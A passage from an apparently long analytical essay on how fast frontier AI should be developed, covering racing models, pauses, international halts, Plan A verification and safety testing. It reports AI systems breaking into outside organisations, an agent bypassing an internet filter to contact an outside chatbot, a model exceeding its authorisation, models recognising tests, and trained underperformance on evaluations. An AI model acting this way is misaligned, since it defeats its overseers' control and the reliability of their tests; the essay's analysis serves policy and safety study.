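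If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the 0.8 point, because beyond it a firm that stops knows its rival will stop too. If firms learn this only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and both may race forever. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with time measured in years, that can happen only if the delay averages more than 15 years, so delay alone isn't much of an obstacle to stopping.

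Distrust is a greater problem. Suppose that in the same example each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being the kind that would ever stop. The outcome then depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive, on average:

- If it takes more than about 2.3 years, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment, although they may also race forever.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Neither ever stops, and catastrophe is certain.
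- If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

Better monitoring can therefore do harm before it does good. The example assumes an extreme hazard rate of 1 per year, and firms facing less danger would need more trust.

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information concerns knowing who is ahead. In their model, teams learn this and then choose a safety level once, with no chance to respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped and can then stop as well. If both models are right, it would help to let companies verify each other's restraint without revealing exactly how capable their AI systems are.

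Real companies can also resume after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this removes their model's limit on how far the race goes, although the threat of resuming could persuade a rival to stop early. They also consider finished technology that remains dangerous, as in Gan's state risk. A higher level of danger can then prolong the race, because firms that already expect a catastrophe have less to lose by continuing.

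### Spending a lead

A front-runner can slow down without anyone's agreement as long as its rivals are still behind. People call this *spending a lead*. Suppose the front-runner is six months ahead of a rival that keeps moving at the front-runner's old speed. It can stop for six months or go at half speed for a year. Either way, it gains six months for safety work before the rival catches up.

The rival may also slow down when the front-runner stops. The AI Futures Project puts America's current lead over China at about four to eight months in raw capability, but estimates that the United States could halt for about a year before China caught up. Much of China's progress comes from algorithms that American companies discovered and from *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A halt would cut off the supply of new American algorithms and models.

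The AI Futures Project assumes that the US government would make all American companies slow down together. A company that stops alone has at most the national lead, and probably less, because the first rival to catch up may well be American. Outsiders also have trouble measuring a company's lead, because companies have stronger models internally than they have released. Two companies that release equally strong models on the same day may be months apart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another racing model, allows for this by making internal capabilities visible only after a delay.

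Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed models, and the length of that lag is how long a new capability stays only with developers who can monitor or withdraw it. Once an open-weight model matches the capability, a pause by the leading developer no longer keeps it from anyone, though the pause still delays the next capability.

A lead of the same number of months can also represent very different leads in capability at different stages. In Gan's full-speed takeoff, AI makes half of its total capability gain in the first fifteen months and the other half in the last three. A company three months ahead at the end therefore leads by half the total gain. But if it stops there, a rival at full speed catches up in three months.

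A year's lead could still be valuable. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Gan's model gives a similar figure, 47%, for a shared slowdown of at most 12 months, but this isn't independent support because Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's estimate.

A country that slows down early normally has less of its lead left when models are more dangerous. The AI Futures Project sees a possible exception, because American companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign state from stealing their models. If the companies race ahead, China might steal their strongest models soon after they build them, and the lead would vanish when it mattered most. Slowing down and using the time to improve security might leave them with a longer lead.

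### Pushing ahead in order to stop later

If a lead can be used to improve safety, a careful developer has a reason to want a bigger one. Anthropic has long given a related reason for building frontier models, which is that powerful AI is coming anyway and it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Justifying a rapid push also requires that the developer be more careful than its rivals, that the push speed them up less than it speeds up the developer, and that the developer stop when it is time to use the lead for safety.

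The last two can be added to the earlier comparison of h and a, the alignment research done in a month without and with capable AI assistants. A push that reaches the threshold m months sooner gives up h × m of research. If rivals match a fraction f of the speedup, the lead grows by only (1 − f) × m months. If q is the chance that the developer spends those months on alignment research at the threshold, the push increases the expected total only if

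> q × (1 − f) × a > h

If AI assistants make research ten times as fast and rivals match half of the push, the developer needs more than a 20% chance of stopping for the push to have a net benefit. If the assistants only triple the speed of research, it needs more than a 67% chance. If rivals match nine-tenths of the push, there is no net benefit even with a tenfold speedup and a developer that is certain to stop. These thresholds leave out the danger of having stronger models sooner.

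A developer cannot easily know that it is more careful than its rivals, who may believe the same about themselves. If they all push ahead for that reason, nobody gains a lead. A developer's caution may also depend on its position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams have the same values, but when everyone knows every team's skill, a leader far in front takes full precautions and one barely ahead takes almost none. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the same idea, although its central findings come from exploratory analysis and the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it. A good safety record built with a comfortable lead is therefore weak evidence of how a company will behave in a close race.

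A push probably speeds up rivals. Stronger American models give Chinese developers better outputs to distil and better weights to steal. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one firm commits to caution, so they would presumably hurry if it committed to speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which undermines even the purely selfish case for racing. A developer could reduce this effect by having excellent security and keeping its progress secret, but rivals who suspected a push might hurry anyway.

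Anthropic's conduct is a test of whether a careful developer will stop. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the dangers of increasingly capable models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Amodei's remarks at the World Economic Forum a month earlier.

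The new position is reasonable in one respect, since a company can't use a lead it doesn't have. In Gan's model, a company that stops alone leaves most of the risk in place. But anyone relying on Anthropic or a similar company to push ahead and then stop should be less confident than before that it will stop. A company that has changed its pledge once can do so again, and it will have the most reason to when its models are most valuable.

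A company that pauses only while it has a significant lead can pause for only a limited time, because pausing uses up the lead. Suppose the company is six months ahead and considers a lead of less than four months insignificant. If its rival keeps going at the same speed, the company can pause for only two months before its rule allows it to resume. If it gained its lead by pushing ahead, it may have given up more research along the way than it can do in those two months.

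One company's change of policy does not prove that no developer would stop, and an honest condition is more useful to outsiders than a promise the company would not keep. But if the chance of stopping is one in four and rivals match half of the push, AI assistants would have to make alignment research more than eight times as fast for the push to be worthwhile. A developer already ahead does not have to take that gamble, because it can slow down and use up its lead without speeding up first.

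## How attempts to slow down succeed or fail

Bostrom compares three ways of slowing AI development. A developer with a lead over its rivals can pause without anyone's permission, but only until a rival catches up. A government can hold back every developer in its country for longer, and an agreement between governments could in principle hold back developers worldwide for decades. In general, the longer a pause can last, the more enforcement it needs and the harder it is to end.

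| | Front-runner slows alone | One government's moratorium | International prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it can last | Until a rival catches up, probably months | Until foreign rivals catch up, or longer if the government accepts that | Decades, if the main powers enforce it everywhere |
| Who could evade it | Every competitor | Foreign developers, and the country's own military if it is exempt | States that refuse to join, and secret projects in states that have joined |
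| What could make it permanent | Almost nothing | Public hostility to the technology itself | Enforcement so tight that nobody anywhere can continue |

Bostrom finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends by itself. A rival that catches up might also agree to pause if the case for caution were clear enough. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months apart now, and it is unclear who is ahead.

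A national moratorium prevents domestic rivals from overtaking the leader, but foreign rivals carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, which allows for China slowing down too.

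Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it as a practical measure than if a mass movement wins it by making the idea of superintelligence shameful. A rule that let developers continue once they met safety standards might be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would probably last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, according to Scher and colleagues. A worldwide prohibition could last much longer. It might also be less likely than a national moratorium to push AI into the military, because it would not have to exempt national security.

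A complete pause is also harder to end. Bostrom compares the decision to launch superintelligence to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can put off every day. Even people who don't procrastinate might delay forever. If those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them will prefer to wait some decades. Competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest when a single international body decides.

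A smaller agreement might avoid much of this. If American and Chinese developers were level when they got close to building dangerous systems, neither would have a lead it could use up by slowing down. Their governments could still suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, including compute overhang. The others depend on various conditions, and advocates of a pause have answers to several of them.

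If a pause comes too early, people may see no benefit and refuse to pause again later. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Waiting to start a halt also allows chips to spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres. These are good reasons to start an international halt early, but they matter less for a short pause inside one laboratory that holds the only copy of its model.

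Campaigners can also lose credibility if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows. The letter of March 2023 is a partial test of this. Developers did not adopt the six-month pause it proposed, and nothing terrible happened. Yet by 2026 Amodei and Altman, neither of whom had signed the letter, were both calling for slower development. The episode evidently did not discredit the idea of slowing down for long, although the security incidents of 2026 probably did much to revive it.

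If a pause covers only some developers, the work can move to less careful companies, less cooperative countries or secret projects. If it exempts national security, the work can move to the military. Bostrom expects that shift to bring more destructive uses, less public oversight, a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup and perhaps less competent alignment research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence to private companies, and thinks it might take them over.

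Scher and colleagues would prevent evasion by enforcing their agreement everywhere, first with export controls and sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting forbidden projects in other ways. This makes cheating harder but a wrong accusation more dangerous. Bostrom's list includes conflict between countries that accuse each other of breaking a deal.

A temporary pause can also become a permanent ban, especially if nobody has agreed beforehand on what would end it. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting their halt. Alignment researchers would need a track record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. The conditions also include strong protection against misuse and a single project under worldwide monitoring. The first condition may be very hard to meet, because researchers who are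 barred from building stronger models would struggle to show that they can align them.

Enforcing a halt could itself become oppressive. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare an international halt with three other futures, including an American government race to superintelligence. They rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking in a bad outcome, such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship. They rate the American race as high-risk on all of these except misuse. The ratings are their own judgments, and both favour a halt, so the medium rating is a notable concession.

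The main reply is that the present course is worse. Scher and colleagues argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its orders, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The comparison with the present course is convincing if superintelligence is near, but otherwise people would put up with the surveillance to prevent something that was not about to happen.

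Other failures are political. Companies might unite against a campaign and push safety researchers aside, a recession might make people more hostile to one another, or legislators might create paperwork without addressing the real dangers. But Bostrom notes that a campaign that fails to win a pause could still bring more money for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative.

### A halt enforced through chips and research

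Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that is a detailed version of the early pause Yudkowsky and Soares want. All the lead authors work at Soares's institute, MIRI. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing models.

The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training would be illegal above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and be unrestricted below 10^22. The upper limit is low, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that many operations.

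To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Investigators would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, but tamper-resistant devices on them could later do some of the monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible devices, including a built-in cap on the number of operations, but acknowledges that not all of them are ready for use.

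Limits on chips are not enough if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could do with 10^22 operations what takes 10^24 today, without being monitored. A single invention can also reduce the computing power needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

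Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit on computing power for training whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less than before. But inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that remained legal.

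The proposal leaves existing chips in place, mainly so that people can keep using today's AI, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but far fewer governments would sign. Scher and colleagues admit that even their milder version lacks political support, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Barnett and Scher similarly recommend building an "off switch", the collective ability to stop AI development, before anyone agrees to use it.

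### Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same two governments slow AI down without stopping it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes a deal in which the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. New chips are fairly easy to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips.

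From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and put huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment, inside guarded data centres and under constant monitoring. Superintelligence follows in 2040. The plan combines a slowdown with a long pause beyond the threshold. It relies on containment during the pause because nobody yet knows whether the AIs are aligned.

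The plan avoids delaying superintelligence further because the deal might collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The hidden 1.5% of chips is another reason not to delay further. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but better chips and algorithms would shorten that time.

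In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo described how verification would work with two kinds of data centre. In the first, the connections between chips would be so slow that training on them would be very inefficient. These centres would serve customers in private, as data centres do now. In the second, developers would train models and do research, and everything they did there would be published. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Switzerland and Singapore would check this.

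According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware in each data centre, and one centre that both sides trust, where they could check each other's records without revealing secrets.

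The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for publishing AI research, while the MIRI proposal would forbid much of it. A reader in an online discussion of Plan A fears that open research will produce an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Kokotajlo's side replied that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only American and Chinese officials could see the research, both governments would still know about such an algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

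Visibility also doesn't settle how people should respond to what they see. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real decision procedures. The plan explains in detail how each government can watch the other's computing power, but not how the two would decide whether a worrying experiment may continue.

### Davidson's criticism

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A might make its own collapse much more dangerous. Under the plan, capabilities would rise mainly through more chips while governments hold back better software. The world would have about a hundred times its 2030 computing power by 2033, and about ten thousand times by 2040.

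How fast a takeoff would be after a collapse depends on how much research speeds up with extra chips. Davidson uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that ten times the computing power makes a takeoff about five times as fast. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo guessed about three times. For a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal, the two figures give:

| Deal collapses in | Length at five times the speed | Length at three times the speed |
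|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15 days | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 4 to 5 days |

The plan would enforce the deal through mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres.

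Davidson sees three weaknesses in this. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the cheat could have copied its new model elsewhere. Destroying the data centres might also take days, especially if the cheat had prepared to defend them. And the wronged country might decide not to destroy them, which worries him most.

Suppose the United States cheats in 2040. If China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy the Chinese ones. Both countries keep some older chips in storage, but most of those are American, so China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. China would do this only if it still believed that a fast takeoff was likely to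 end in disaster for everyone.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible but would give AI systems control of weapons before people had worked out how far to trust them.

Davidson's main alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. Less unused potential would accumulate, and if the approach turned out badly, governments could add chips later, which would be much easier than destroying trillions of dollars' worth of existing ones. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and it may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. He isn't sure which route is safer, but he leans towards starting with software because it is easier to reverse. That seems a sound reason as long as nobody knows whether the threat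 of destruction would work.

Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A, and his objection depends on how dangerous the alternative is. If a takeoff at the present pace had a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one could hardly add to the risk. But the plan could greatly increase the risk if that chance were 10% and a shortage of chips would have kept the takeoff slow without the plan. Kokotajlo calls the destruction of data centres a fail-safe and says the deal could go ahead without it, at greater risk.

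### The letter and the pauses of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

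Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted the option. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem that the racing models describe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, and that Altman had discussed the need for slower development with the White House.

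The companies stopped some of their work that summer and autumn, each time after the company's own AI systems had done something they were not supposed to do.

| Company | Apparent trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
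| Anthropic, August | Its models broke into three outside organisations during faulty security tests | External cybersecurity tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got round an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Open-ended when announced |

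OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports what triggered the September pause. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) instead links that pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

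OpenAI spent at least part of August tightening its controls. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), it also stopped internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet the new standard. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. In September it said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. In internal tests, that model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

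Little evidence suggests that rivals slowed down because OpenAI did. Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's first one, but Anthropic's own incidents are enough to explain it. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, yet ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. But these releases are poor evidence about the pace of training, because companies finish most training before they announce a model. A rival could have slowed its training in August without anyone outside noticing until the following year.

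The pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop valuable work even when no law requires it and its competitors haven't promised to do the same. OpenAI even gave up a planned release. But the companies were reacting to failures that had already happened, and the August pauses were too short to change much. In Gan's model, stopping all development for two weeks at the start of takeoff, while safety research continued as usual, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73.5%, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only parts of their work.

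These pauses also do not show what a company would do if stopping for a year meant losing first place. A two-week pause uses up perhaps a tenth of a five-month lead. It may protect the company from lawsuits, regulation and further embarrassment, so a developer that cared only about profit might have done the same. We would need to see a company stop for longer, before an accident and with a rival close behind, to learn whether fear of catastrophe can outweigh competition.

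Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposes three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, and ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match it. This was the easiest step to take alone, because a company can admit evaluators without giving up any of its lead. It could also help with the other two, since companies are more likely to slow down together if someone they trust can confirm that their rivals have done so.

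### What governments did

Donald Trump was unwilling to slow AI down. By mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

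China was more open to talks than the Global Times' attack on pacing might suggest. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither country agreed to limit training or let the other inspect its data centres. But Plan A and the MIRI proposal would both need the two governments to talk regularly, and a channel for incidents is close to the transparency measures that Scher and colleagues would start with.

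Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should probably regulate AI strictly before it reaches a deal with China, whereas many in Washington think strict regulation must wait until China agrees to do the same. He regrets that almost nothing important happens in *AI 2040* before the deal. Americans want regulation for reasons of their own, and a government that already restrains its own companies would have something concrete to offer China, and would have inspectors and monitoring equipment in use. If that equipment takes one to two years to develop, it will be ready for a president who decides in 2028 to seek a deal only if someone starts funding it well before then.

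## How to tell which conditions hold

The safest pace depends mostly on five quantities, and nobody has measured any of them well.

| Question | If the answer is "very" | If the answer is "not very" | Best present evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How high is the risk at full speed? | Launch later and accept costly delays | Launch sooner | Surveys and forecasts, from 5% to 75% | They are opinions about different events |
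| How productive is safety research? | Slow down, because each month removes a lot of danger | Delay achieves little by itself | Experiments in which people or AI agents repair known faults | A better test score may not mean a lower chance of catastrophe |
| How well do its results carry over to stronger models? | Pause early | Pause later, closer to the dangerous models | Old methods tried on new models | There are few cases, and newer models may recognise more tests |
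| How dangerous are the systems already in use? | Avoid long pauses that leave them in use | A pause adds little risk | Incidents and tests of dangerous abilities | Companies can keep some incidents private, and small incidents are poor evidence about rare disasters |
| How long is the lead? | The leader can slow down alone | The leader needs an agreement | Comparisons of released models | Companies keep stronger models to themselves |

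No single answer is enough to decide whether to wait. For example, even a 75% risk is no reason to wait if research achieves nothing and nothing else improves in the meantime.

### How high the risk is

Estimates range from 5% to 75% partly because people are estimating different things. The AI Futures Project's 75% is the risk if a full-speed takeoff happens. The 25% from the forecasters at Samotsvety covers the whole period up to 2100, so it includes the chance that misaligned AI never arrives or that governments restrain it. Someone who thinks a full-speed takeoff has a one-in-three chance of happening by 2100, and that there is no other route to a takeover, could accept both figures, because a third of 75% is 25%.

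The median estimates of 5% to 10% among surveyed AI researchers probably also reflect a real disagreement. Measured by cumulative hazard, a 75% risk is 27 times as large as a 5% risk.

Nobody can find out which conditions hold by waiting for results, because the decisive result would be the catastrophe. But some decisions don't require an exact risk estimate. An early pause can lower the total risk whether that risk is 10% or 75%, as the value of a month of pause showed. The best launch date is much more sensitive to the estimate, and in Bostrom's simplest timing model the best wait can range from nothing to many years.

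### Why a fixed date is worse

If a government ordered a 12-month pause, development would restart on the same day whether researchers solved the main problems in month four or learned nothing all year.

Gan compares rules of this kind with a ceiling on monthly risk. A rule that fixes how a company divides its computing power also fixes when its models reach each level of capability, so the risk rises if safety research turns out to be weak. Under a ceiling, the company has to slow down until research has made the next step safe enough. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling that causes 12 months of delay at the assumed safety productivity causes 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

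Fixed dates do have advantages. Anyone can check them, and companies can plan around them. They also give companies less reason to influence the evidence than a rule that responds to it does.

### What a safety test can show

In Bostrom's testing model, the probability that a system fails a test equals its true risk. Before any test, the developer considers risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, so the average risk is 50%.

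Suppose the system passes its first test. A system with a 1% risk passes 99% of the time, and one with a 99% risk passes 1% of the time. The pass probabilities for all seven levels add up to 3.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the true risk is 1% is now 0.99/3.5, or 28%, and the chance that it is 99% is 0.01/3.5, or 0.3%. The average risk falls to 20%.

The next table continues the example but leaves out the safety work that Bostrom's developer does between tests. The last column is for a system that recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those.

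| Results so far | Average risk if the system recognises no tests | Average risk if it recognises nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One pass | 20% | 48% |
| Three passes | 9% | 45% |
| Ten passes | 4% | 35% |
| One failure | 80% | 80% |

Even with honest results, passing tests is much better evidence that a system is not very dangerous than that it is safe. After ten passes, there is a 56% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 37% chance that it is 5%. Ruling out a 1% risk takes roughly 300 passes in a row, because a system with that risk would pass that many only about 5% of the time.

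Bostrom notes that the value of tests depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results. A company that has already announced a release date may be unwilling or unable to change it.

### When a system recognises the test

A developer that doesn't know the system recognises tests will use the wrong column and, after ten passes, put the risk at 4% when the evidence supports an estimate of 35%. This is a practical worry because OpenAI's o3 model recognised tests more often after the training that seemed to make it more honest.

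A failure is equally strong evidence in both columns, because it can occur only in a test the system did not recognise. Developers should therefore take a failure seriously even after many passes. They can also study how a system behaves in ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. But ordinary work seldom gives a system a realistic chance to seize control, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

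Companies may also want their models to look weak. If a government limited computing power for research once models became good enough at AI research, a company could train its models to do badly on tests of that skill. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Auditors could train the model further on AI research tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities, and use AI systems to search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

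### When a measure reaches its ceiling

Some capability tests have become too easy. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026, it said that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It might therefore be hard to tell a model that can manage 20-hour tasks from one that can manage 200-hour tasks.

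In August 2026, IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) cited a doubling time of about seven months for these task lengths. At that rate, a tenfold difference is almost two years of progress. If the doubling time is four months, which is closer to several recent estimates, it is just over one year. A rule that tightens when the measured length reaches 100 hours could remain loose long after models had actually passed that point.

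Using several measures helps, but they may disagree. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests suggested its Mythos models had moved onto a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. A rule triggered by acceleration would have taken effect under Anthropic's measure but not Epoch's.

The AI Futures Project would base its rules on a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with more weight on risky abilities like automating AI research. It would include some tests that companies cannot see in advance, which makes cheating more difficult, though someone would still have to keep writing harder questions. It would also let auditors examine models that companies use only internally.

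### An adaptive speed limit

A regulator will usually know less than the companies it regulates, and companies may suffer only part of the harm they cause. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for the best rule in that situation. It distinguishes *learning by doing*, where people find out about a technology by using more of it, from *learning by waiting*, where they find out as time passes.

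Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. At full scale, society gains 10 a year if the technology is safe and loses 8 a year if it is dangerous. Using it at a tenth of full scale for a year reveals whether it is safe. Nobody can reduce the scale afterwards. The company gets all of any gain but bears only half of any loss. Over two years, the possible plans have the following results.

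| Plan | Result for society if safe | If dangerous | Average for society | Average for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 20 | −16 | 2 | 6 |
| A tenth in the first year, then full scale only if safe | 11 | −1.6 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

Society does better with the cautious plan, but the company prefers to start at full scale. Limiting the first year to one-tenth of full scale solves the problem. If people could learn just as much from a year without using the technology, society would do better still, with an average of 5. Belrose's objection to a pause amounts to saying that alignment researchers learn mainly by doing.

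In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator works out the development path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. It caps companies at that path and revises the cap as evidence arrives. It does not penalise companies for going slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever a company might secretly know and however strongly it favours the technology's benefits over its harms.

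The proof has two parts. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator cannot do better than choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome than that path gives. If the company knows more, it may go slower because it has seen signs of danger or wants to keep the option of stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this caution never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own path would.

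Without a hard limit on experimentation, a company may keep finding just enough good news to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, shows that this can lead to arbitrarily bad results in the worst case.

When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only rule, among those with the best guarantee, that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. It therefore doesn't depend on a promise the regulator might want to break. The regulator in the model always has the same aims, but a real government's aims can change after an election, and it could then abandon the rule.

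Koh and Sanguanmoo say their result still holds if safety work can turn a dangerous technology into a safe one over time. But to decide how high to set the limit, a regulator also needs some view of how dangerous AI is and how fast people are learning about it. The result also covers only one company, so it doesn't help with rivals who ignore the limit.

### The rules on offer

The AI Futures Project suggests four ways for the US government to slow AI development, with example numbers.

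| Option | Example | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips and whether it publishes the research |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models do AI research |
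| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

It would start with the pause, which is the simplest, and move to the others as the government became able to enforce them. It recommends choosing only one of the middle two.

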